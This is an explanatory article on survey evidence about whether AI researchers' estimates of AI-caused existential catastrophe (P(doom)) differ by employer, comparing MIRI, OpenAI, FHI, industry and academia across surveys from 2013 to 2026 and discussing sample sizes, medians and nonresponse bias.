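# How AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe differ by employer: the survey evidence

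## What the surveys ask and whom they count

Some surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers include a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. The answers range from about zero to near certainty. A few of these surveys also record where each respondent works. Some people conclude from this information that staff at AI companies, nonprofits and universities give very different estimates, others that their estimates are much the same, and others that their answers lean toward their employers' interests. Judging between these conclusions requires knowing what the surveyors asked and which respondents were counted in each group.

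An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as people surviving but losing control of their future for good. A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe is informally called their P(doom). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gives the range of public estimates as effectively zero, from the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

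### A probability with no track record

P(doom) is a degree of confidence rather than a frequency, because nobody has records of many civilisations that built advanced AI in the way an insurer has records of many drivers. Someone who answers 10% professes to be about as sure of catastrophe as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for arriving at the number. Each person weighs how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it do what people want, and how well governments will cope. The answers are also hard to check afterwards, since a century without catastrophe is compatible with both 10% and 1%.

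The fullest case for surveying AI researchers about the future of AI is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a large survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace and colleagues argue that governments and companies have to act on some guess about where AI is going, that nobody has an established method for making such guesses well, and that AI researchers at least know the technology and how fast it has moved. They concede that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and they warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Their case is modest and, within those limits, seems right.

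Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invite speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism, and that such talk draws attention away from harms already under way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their own survey instead asked researchers an open question about the one thing that worries them most. That is a good question, but it differs from asking how likely extinction is, because a researcher can put 10% on extinction and still answer "misinformation", which is already here.

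The definition of catastrophe also varies between surveys, sometimes by a lot. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Rob Bensinger (2021) asked how likely the future was to have drastically less value than it could have had. He asked this once about too little technical safety research as the cause, and once about AI systems failing to do what their deployers intended. One respondent pointed out that this wording might include a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still.

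*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) used a still broader definition, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader noted that this seems to include a nuclear war that a well-behaved advanced AI would have prevented if someone had built one in time. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but had not made that clear.

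Two recent expert panels use thresholds well below existential catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets its threshold at the death of more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. Humanity could recover from either. A permanent loss of control to AI systems in which nobody died would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet the Institute's threshold. Because definitions differ in these ways, an estimate from nonprofit employees in one survey can't be directly compared with an estimate from company employees in another. The employer gap is therefore the difference between the typical estimates of two employer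 groups who answered the same question.

### Three kinds of employer

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent nonprofits are research or grant-making organisations outside companies and universities. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to end badly, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The university category includes both ordinary computer science departments and specialised groups like the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

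Many people don't fit neatly into one employer category. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024, was part of the University of Oxford, but it relied heavily on philanthropic money and its staff studied existential risk. CHAI has also drawn on philanthropic grants. Counting these centres as "university" groups their staff with thousands of academics who work on image recognition or robot arms and may hardly have thought about extinction. Counting them as "nonprofit" ignores who employed the staff. When a survey has few respondents, this choice could create or erase a gap between the groups' estimates.

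Safety teams inside companies raise a similar problem. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, wanted replies only from people who research long-term AI topics. His contact at OpenAI posted the survey in an internal channel of 85 people and told them to answer only if they fitted that description. The "OpenAI" answers therefore come from the company's long-term-risk researchers and are poor evidence about its other engineers. Field's survey has the opposite problem. It asked respondents what they were currently working on and listed "industry engineer or researcher" and "AI safety researcher or professional" as separate options. A safety researcher at Anthropic could truthfully tick either. If most such people tick the second, the industry average leaves out the industry's most worried researchers.

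People who hold two jobs or move between employers are also hard to classify. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Román Orús as both a co-founder of the company Multiverse Computing and a professor of physics. Paul Christiano ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, then the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute. A survey would have attributed his views on AI risk to a different type of employer depending on the year. Bensinger also wrote directly to people who had recently left OpenAI, and it's not obvious how to classify them either.

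The surveys with thousands of answers can't isolate the frontier labs because their employer categories are too broad. Grace and colleagues compared academia with industry and counted any company as industry, so an engineer at a frontier lab and someone who builds fraud detection for a bank fall into the same group. O'Donovan and colleagues recorded three sectors: universities and research organisations, firms, and the public sector. Staff of independent nonprofits presumably chose the first, which groups them with professors. Of these surveys, only Bensinger's let people name their employer, but just 44 people replied and 27 of them filled in the field. None wrote DeepMind, although he had sent the survey there.

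### Averages in small groups

Suppose five people at one organisation give estimates of 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here about 22%, which is well above four of the five answers.

One person's answer of 90% accounts for nearly all of the gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 22%. Without it, the mean of the other four answers is 5.25% and the median is still 5%. That answer raises the mean by 17 percentage points in a group of five, but would raise it by less than 0.2 points in a group of 500 whose other members also averaged 5.25%. A 17-point increase is enough to look like a difference in organisational culture when it may only reflect who happened to respond.

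The median is more stable, but it can still shift. If a colleague with an estimate of 30 had replied in place of one of the two who said 5, the five answers would be 1, 5, 10, 30 and 90, and the median would double to 10%. The median also doesn't reflect how extreme the high answers are, although a group in which a fifth of the members expect doom differs from one in which nobody does. The mean and median can differ widely even in large samples. For the extinction question quoted above, Grace and colleagues had 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Comparing one employer's mean with another's median can therefore show a gap even if both groups gave the same answers.

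### Who replies, and what a reply reveals

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had a response rate of 56% from 135 invited researchers, Bensinger about 38% from roughly 117, Grace and colleagues 15%, and Field 10%. Not all surveyors count responses the same way. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4% of their invitations. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public self-nomination form, for which no response rate exists.

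A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who answer differ in their views from those who do not, an error called nonresponse bias. Scott Alexander, in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, worries that the least speculative-minded experts may have thought the subject of the early surveys stupid and not responded. Busy, worried people could just as easily have ignored them. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the problem by describing their survey only vaguely in the invitation and by paying participants. They looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

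*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, shows how large the effect of self-selection might be. Before the event, the median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question fell in the 40–60% band. The different population, the changes in wording and answer format, and the gap of more than two years since the AI Impacts survey could also have contributed to this result.

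Nonresponse can distort a comparison between employers if worried staff are more likely to reply at one workplace than at another. Suppose a company and a university department each have fifty people who would put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and fifty who would put it at 20%. If forty worried and ten unworried people reply at the company, its median is 20%. If the proportions are reversed at the university, its median is 2%. The survey would then show an 18-point gap between two groups with the same beliefs, even with a 50% response rate in both. Bensinger checked whether his MIRI colleagues had replied more readily than others. They made up about 15% of the people he contacted and about 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were probably not much more likely to reply. His check can't show whether the MIRI staff who replied held similar views to those who didn't.

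Even if everyone replied, a survey would record only the beliefs people are willing to state. These can differ from what they actually think when they know who will read their answers. Bensinger warned that his respondents knew he puts a high probability on AI risk and may have shaded their answers toward his. He removed names before publishing the data, but that didn't hide them from him. Saeri and colleagues collected answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, partly to limit the influence of respondents' commercial or policy interests. Anonymity reduces the fear of exposure but doesn't help much if the belief itself is vague, and many of Bensinger's respondents said that their probabilities were unstable or might change with more thought.

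Any gap between employers could arise in three ways. Sorting means people with different beliefs choose, get hired by, or leave different employers. Influence means a workplace changes what its staff believe. Reporting pressure means a workplace or peer group changes what people say without changing what they believe.

The table lists the main surveys that either recorded respondents' employment or recruited them through named organisations. Only the surveys by Bensinger and by Grace and colleagues asked respondents to estimate something close to P(doom).

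| Survey | Date | Population | Respondents | Employer categories | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | August 2020 | AI safety and governance researchers | 75 | Invitations by organisation; no published breakdown | Probability of each scenario, assuming a catastrophe |
| Bensinger | May 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | Named employer, optional | Probability |
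| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | Academia; industry | Probability |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | University or research organisation; firm; public sector | Worries and attitudes |
| Field | Published 2025 | Mostly machine-learning authors | 111 | Academic; industry; AI safety; other | Agreement with statements |
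| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | AI risk experts in 37 countries | 272 | Academia; industry; government; civil society | Probability of lesser catastrophes |

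## The view that employer goes with large differences in estimated risk

On this view, a researcher's employer is a good guide to their P(doom). The evidence comes mostly from small surveys of people who work on AI risk, since the large surveys of machine-learning authors don't separate the relevant employers. The best evidence is Bensinger's May 2021 survey. He published every answer, so anyone can recalculate the results by employer.

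### The May 2021 survey

The survey grew out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risk. Bensinger had criticised an analysis there for giving low odds to a class of AI disasters, and he wanted to know what researchers in the field thought. His first question was about a drastic loss of the future's value caused by "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and his second was about such a loss caused by "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

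In the first question, he asked people to compare our future with that of a world that had made a huge effort on safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built an AI with human-level general ability. Someone who thinks that even this effort might fail, or that companies might ignore its results, should give a lower answer to the first question than to the second. One respondent answered 20% to the first and 90% to the second, explaining that technical research was necessary but that the world also needed much else.

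Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. At OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, he relied on a representative to pass it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. His figure of about 117 recipients is rough, because CHAI's representative gave a number from memory and the OpenAI number is a guess at how many people in a large internal channel worked on those topics. FHI's representative deliberately sent the survey to a broad group, and three of the ten FHI respondents ticked neither "technical safety" nor "governance or strategy" as their work. The FHI answers therefore cover a wider range of staff than the MIRI answers.

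The median reply was 20% on the first question and 30% on the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. The table shows the figures by affiliation, calculated from the published answers and rounded. One of the 44 respondents gave ranges instead of single numbers and is included only in the number of replies.

| Affiliation | Replies | Q1 median | Q1 mean | Q1 range | Q2 median | Q2 mean | Q2 range |
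|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 26–98% | 70% | 80% | 66–98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 10–68% | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 16% | 5–25% | 42.5% | 35% | 6–50% |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 19% | 8–50% | 15% | 27% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 13% | 2–25% | 26% | 21% | 2–30% |
| DeepMind | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| None given | 17 | 20% | 33% | 3–92% | 35% | 45% | 3–95% |
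| All | 44 | 20% | 30% | 2–98% | 30% | 40% | 2–98% |

On the second question, the lowest answer from MIRI is 66%, and the highest from anyone who named a different employer is 63%. Nobody who named OpenAI went above 30%. Randomly assigning the five MIRI labels among the 27 people who named an employer would put them on the five highest answers about once in 80,000 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although a skew in who chose to reply remains possible. The groups overlap on the first question, where three of the other 22 people gave a higher answer than MIRI's lowest.

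This is very strong evidence that the MIRI respondents differed from the rest, but much weaker evidence that employers in general differ. On the second question, differences between employers' average answers account for about 61% of the variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) among the 27 people who named an employer. Without the five MIRI answers, that share falls to about 11%, while shuffling the remaining employer labels at random would give about 14% on average. Bensinger commented that, judging by his chart, the organisations seemed to disagree a fair amount even without MIRI. Their means do range from 21% at OpenAI to 39% at CHAI, but the CHAI mean comes from only two people, who answered 15% and 63%.

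Respondents at the same employer could disagree widely. At FHI, six of the ten respondents answered the second question with estimates of 10% to 15%, and the other four gave estimates of 40% to 56%.

Grouping the same answers by type of employer makes the pattern look more general than it is. The nine people at the two independent nonprofits, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, have a median of 66% on the second question, compared with 26% for the six at OpenAI and 15% for the twelve at the two university centres. But every Open Philanthropy answer is below every MIRI answer, and the 66% is the lowest answer from MIRI. If another Open Philanthropy employee with a typical view had replied instead of the MIRI employee who gave that answer, the nonprofit median would have been 50%. The survey therefore supports a claim about MIRI but provides very little evidence about nonprofits as a class.

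The 17 people who left the affiliation field blank are a serious problem for the view, because five of them gave 70% or more on the second question. These five may have worked at MIRI, where twelve of the 17 recipients are unaccounted for, which would leave the gap in place. But if they worked at OpenAI or FHI, or had recently left OpenAI, the clean separation in the table would partly reflect who was willing to name an employer.

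### Forecasts made before the results

A gap is more convincing if people predicted it than if someone found it by looking through the data. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021) described Bensinger's methods and invited readers to guess the answers before he released the results. One reader expected people at MIRI to put existential risk from AI at about 50% on average, and people elsewhere at about 10%. For the first question, he guessed 40% and 7%. The actual means on that question were 70% and about 19%. He predicted the direction correctly but underestimated both means and the gap between them, which was 51 percentage points rather than 33.

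He also guessed a median of 5% on the first question for people outside MIRI. Bensinger replied that the true figure was 10%, but the median of the published answers is 12.5%, because the two middle answers are 10% and 15%.

A second reader forecast the mean for each organisation. On the second question, the reader guessed 60% for MIRI (the actual mean was 80%), 18% for CHAI (39%), 15% for OpenAI (21%), 11% for FHI (27%) and 8% for Open Philanthropy (35%). All five guesses were too low, which the reader attributed to being more optimistic than the field. The forecast correctly placed MIRI first and CHAI second, but it reversed the order of OpenAI, FHI and Open Philanthropy. People who followed the field closely enough to enter a forecasting game knew that MIRI stood apart, but this reader couldn't tell the other organisations from one another.

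In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, CHAI and FHI would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. The first question in his survey covers a similar risk. Among respondents who named one of those employers and described themselves as safety or strategy researchers, 11 of 19 (58%) gave a probability above 10%. He suggested that the field had changed since 2017, and conceded that he should have hedged when he repeated the prediction.

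All five MIRI researchers in that group gave more than 10%, but only six of the other 14 did. A MIRI employee had overestimated how far researchers elsewhere agreed with his colleagues, as one would expect if workplaces differ and people judge the field partly by those around them. However, five of the eight researchers who counted against his prediction answered exactly 10%. Had he predicted "10% or more", he would have been right, because 16 of the 19 (84%) gave such an answer. The failed prediction is weak evidence of an employer gap because its failure depends so much on how people treat a round number.

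### A company with answers like MIRI's

High estimates come from employees of companies as well as nonprofits, as the *Conjecture internal survey* of April 2023 shows. Conjecture is an AI company that Connor Leahy founded to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The 23 employees who replied gave a median estimate of 70%, and a mean of 59%, for the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly permanent. When the question also covered deliberate misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%.

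These numbers are more useful than most because the *Conjecture internal survey* borrowed the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which Grace and colleagues also used. Six months later, Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% among AI authors at large. The difference between 80% and 5% is hard to attribute to the definition of catastrophe, although the two groups also differ in what they work on and how long they have thought about the subject.

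One reader of the *Conjecture internal survey* argued that the results would have looked much the same whatever the true level of risk. Leahy's own estimate was around 90%, by the reader's recollection, and organisations tend to attract people who think like their leaders. The reader added that the same numbers from Facebook's AI staff would have been much stronger evidence of high risk. This is a good reason not to raise one's own P(doom) on hearing what Conjecture's staff believe. If anything, though, the argument supports the claim that employers differ, and explains the difference by people joining organisations that share their views.

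Conjecture is a small company founded out of fear of AI, and it resembles MIRI far more than it resembles OpenAI in 2021. The claim should therefore change, because an organisation's founding purpose may be a better guide to its staff's estimates than its legal form.

### An older division between groups of experts

Estimates differed between groups of experts well before frontier labs had large staffs. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist at some point. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

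| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe | Median probability of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% | 90% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% | 60% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% | 50% |
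| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% | 55% |

The highest average is four times the lowest. Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups "theoretical" and the last two "technical", and describe the difference between the pairs as notable. The labels don't fit very well, since they also say that the vast majority of participants in the general-intelligence conferences did technical work. Those participants shared a commitment to building general AI, and they were much more confident than any other group that superintelligence, a machine far better than every human at most professions, would follow within a generation. Expecting it sooner may have made catastrophe seem more likely to them. That doesn't explain the philosophers' estimate of catastrophe, which was three times the Greek researchers' even though the philosophers were only slightly more confident that superintelligence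 would follow that soon.

The higher a group's response rate, the higher its estimate. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the two most worried groups were drawn, so those people knew who was writing to them, whereas most of the others presumably did not. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased. To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by email and got three more replies. They compared those replies with the rest only on when human-level AI would arrive, so nobody knows whether the Greek researchers who didn't answer, who were the majority, were more or less worried than the 26 who did.

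This precedent is only suggestive. Conference attendance and citation rank are not the same as employer, and people who belonged to several groups had their answers counted in each. The figures are also means, so a few very high answers could have raised the first two. Müller and Bostrom mention an older poll of 67 computer scientists, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie conducted in the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question on machines eventually taking over human affairs thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. They disagreed before any organisation had been founded to address that risk, so employer isn't needed to explain all disagreement of this kind.

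### Newer evidence from 2026

In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, the Centre for Effective Altruism's small meeting for leaders of the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

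These numbers are close to what Bensinger found five years earlier, and far above the 5% median among AI authors. The comparison is rough because the organisers asked about catastrophe from any cause. One respondent said that most of their probability of extinction came from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put extinction below 10%, but thought disempowerment considerably more likely and wasn't sure whether that would be bad.

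The survey's respondents attend the same meetings and read the same memos, but their risk estimates differed by as much as 90 percentage points. The published results give no breakdown by employer, so readers can't tell how much of that disagreement went with where people worked. The organisers did compare respondents by when they expected AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

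Commenters disagreed about how representative the attendees were. One said that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing an outlook, which he guessed made up perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that polling them afterwards created an echo chamber. One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for that outlook. Another commenter listed five communities with distinct views, including one around MIRI and one around Anthropic, and an attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The median of 25% therefore depends heavily on who was invited. The disagreement is also a small piece of evidence for the view, since people inside the field find it natural to name its factions after organisations.

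The same objection applies to surveys of frontier lab staff. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* complained that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI are a selected group, and compared citing their views without a caveat to citing a poll of specialists in one branch of philosophy. The objection is fair if the purpose is to learn how dangerous AI is, but selection distorts a comparison of employers only when it differs between them. It did differ in the 2021 survey. MIRI's whole research team received the survey, but at OpenAI only the people who worked on long-term AI were supposed to answer, and they were probably more worried than the company's average engineer. A survey of everyone at OpenAI might well have shown a larger gap between the two employers.

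Interviews published in March 2026 suggest some reasons why workplaces might produce different beliefs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes an "epistemic divide" between frontier companies and universities over AI systems that could take over AI research. Every participant from a frontier company had considered the possibility and reported regular discussions of it at work. Academics described a sceptical environment, shaped by decades of unkept promises about AI and by peer review that rewards criticism. One participant said that people inside the labs remember what the models could do two and four years earlier, and the arguments against further progress that had since proved wrong.

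These interviews are only indirect evidence about the employer gap, since no participant is reported as giving a higher or lower P(doom) because of their employer. They do suggest that the gap could run in a direction people don't expect, with lab staff more worried than academics. Lab staff who see rapid progress every day may find catastrophe easier to imagine than professors who doubt that the technology will get that far. Participants at the labs also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, which would widen the gap even if nobody changed their mind.

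### The employers of 2021 and those of 2026

No survey has since repeated Bensinger's comparison, and the parallel survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did not report results by employer. Bensinger's table of results is therefore still the main evidence for this view, but the organisations in it have changed a great deal. FHI, which supplied more named replies than any other employer, no longer exists. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. MIRI has moved most of its effort from technical research to persuading the public and governments, so its current staff do different work from the research team that answered in 2021. DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI was a research company without a mass-market product when its six employees replied, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

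The survey also missed most of today's frontier labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them may have been among the recent leavers Bensinger contacted, but no respondent listed Anthropic as an affiliation. He didn't send the survey to Meta, and neither xAI nor the Chinese company DeepSeek existed yet.

The 2021 data include six answers from OpenAI and none from Anthropic, Google or Meta. A public statement from July 2026 gives some idea of how much that leaves out. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the statement's list of signatories, all presented as employees of frontier AI companies. It lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Signing a statement isn't the same as giving a probability, and the list doesn't show how large each company is.

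## The view that employer type makes little difference

On this view, you can predict almost nothing about an AI researcher's P(doom) from whether they work for a company or a university. Its supporters can accept that MIRI and Conjecture are exceptions, because when their staff answered these surveys, both were small organisations working on the dangers of advanced AI, and they employed a tiny share of the people who built or studied it. Even in Bensinger's survey, the differences between the other employers were no larger than randomly shuffling the employer labels would produce. The larger surveys show that the thousands of researchers outside such organisations mostly don't divide by employer.

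### Industry and academia in the AI Impacts survey

The best evidence comes from the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 92% of them, of which 18,459 worked. Before the main mailing, they offered $50 to one trial group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered the money to everyone. In total, 2,778 people took part, or 15%.

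These respondents differ greatly from Bensinger's, who worked on long-term AI risk. Only about one in ten people in this sample said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If employers shape estimates across the whole profession, and not just within a small community that regularly discusses catastrophe, the effect should appear in a sample like this one.

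All respondents got a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most also got one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer on extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Grace and colleagues don't say which of the three wordings this comparison used, or whether they pooled the answers. This matters a little because the median for one wording was 10% among everyone who saw it.

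On the question about long-run effects, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The table gives the median for each outcome separately, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Sector | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (such as human extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

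Industry respondents gave somewhat higher probabilities to the two good outcomes, but the medians for the two bad outcomes, in the last two columns, are identical. These medians show no sign that company researchers play down the danger.

The matching medians across sectors are more informative because the survey did find differences between other groups. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. The median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

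One of the survey's comparisons by how much people had thought deserves less trust. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of people who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But they also report a median of 5% on the same question for people who had thought more. If the two figures describe the same group, they can't both be right, because when 71% of a group answer above 10%, the median must be above 10% too. The gap between 9% and 5% on the extinction question is safer to quote.

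Differences within each sector must have been very large. On the most widely asked version of the extinction question, the middle half of all answers spanned 19 percentage points, and the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically fall from the mean) was 23 points. Grace and colleagues noted in their preprint that one respondent in ten put at least a 25% chance on outcomes in the range of human extinction. Because individuals disagreed this much and the two sectors had the same median, knowing a researcher's sector is almost no help in guessing their estimate. Grace and colleagues treat the match between sectors as one of several signs that their main result is robust. That result is that most AI researchers see a more than trivial risk of extinction.

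### What two equal medians can conceal

Two groups with different views can easily have the same median of 5%, because people like round numbers and many of them answer exactly 5%. On the question about long-run effects, about 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. The remaining fifth gave answers in between, presumably mostly 5%.

Grace and colleagues print only medians for employers, and two sectors can have the same median even if their answers differ widely. Suppose that 49% of academics put the chance of disaster below 5%, 20% put it at exactly 5%, and 31% put it at 10% or more, while in industry the shares are 31%, 20%, and 49%. The median is 5% in both sectors, although a much larger share of industry researchers see at least a 10% chance. There is no sign that the real answers looked like this, but they could have ruled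 it out by printing each sector's mean or the share of each sector above 10%.

Neither the journal article nor the preprint gives the number of respondents in each sector. The anonymised answers are public, so it may be possible to recover the numbers from them. Without those numbers, a reader can't calculate how large a difference the comparison could have missed.

Industry researchers, though, were less likely to reply. To check for nonresponse bias, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to identify each person's employer. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference on any characteristic. Given the overall response rate of 15%, this implies that only about one in ten industry researchers replied.

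The low response rate among industry authors hardly affects the survey's overall result. The sectors had the same median, so giving industry answers more weight to make up for the missing people would leave the overall result about where it was. Nonresponse matters more for the comparison between sectors, because the nine in ten industry authors who didn't reply may have held different views from those who did. Nobody knows whether their answers would have raised the industry median, lowered it or left it unchanged.

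### Existential risk as the greatest worry

In the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their greatest worry about AI rather than estimate a probability. They drew their sample from researchers who wrote 43,325 AI preprints posted between January 2020 and February 2024. They chose preprints over journal articles because researchers in companies and the public sector often post them. They invited 99,516 people in June 2024 and offered no payment.

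Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 replied to the open question. The team sorted these replies into 51 categories, with up to three categories per reply. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of replies, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned humans losing their agency or purpose to machines. Some of those people may well have had an existential catastrophe in mind, so the 3.4% figure probably undercounts the researchers who worried most about one.

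Karanam, who did most of the team's sorting, reports in the post *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share was about the same in universities and companies. The result is more convincing because the team had expected a difference. O'Donovan and colleagues chose sector as one of five characteristics to test because they thought the different incentives of companies, universities and public bodies would affect what researchers worried about.

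Employer did make a difference on some other worries. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and less likely to name environmental damage (close to 0% against 2%). They were also more likely to say that the public's fears about AI are exaggerated. That last difference is a problem for the view that employer makes little difference, because it concerns risk directly and is what a cynic would predict. It doesn't contradict the result on existential risk, since someone may think the public worries too much about chatbots and privacy and still fear extinction. But it does limit the claim to existential risk, rather than attitudes to AI in general.

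Whether researchers worried most about existential risk or alignment varied more with their beliefs about the technology than with their sector. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks, is inevitable. Among researchers who thought so, 5% named one of these as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

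The comparison by sector is based on few people, however. About 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations. If the rest answered the open question as often as everyone else and named existential risk at the same 3.4% rate, only about 29 of them gave that answer, including some who worked in government. That is enough to rule out a tenfold difference between companies and universities, but too few to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 4%.

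### A panel that includes policy organisations

Neither of these surveys has a separate category for independent nonprofits. Among large studies, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, has the closest equivalent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that quantify expert and public beliefs about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. The experts are prominent people rather than a random sample, and include highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at frontier companies, and policy specialists from a wide range of organisations.

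The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists when the Institute introduced it. More than half of the computer scientists were professors. The policy specialists came from organizations such as the Brookings Institution, RAND, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Most of these organizations are nonprofits, but some specialize in catastrophic risk, while others, such as the AI Now Institute, are better known for their work on corporate power and existing harms. An average across all the policy organizations could look ordinary even if the staff of one or two were extremely worried.

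Not every LEAP panelist answers every survey. *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, drew replies from 277 experts between mid-August and mid-September: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

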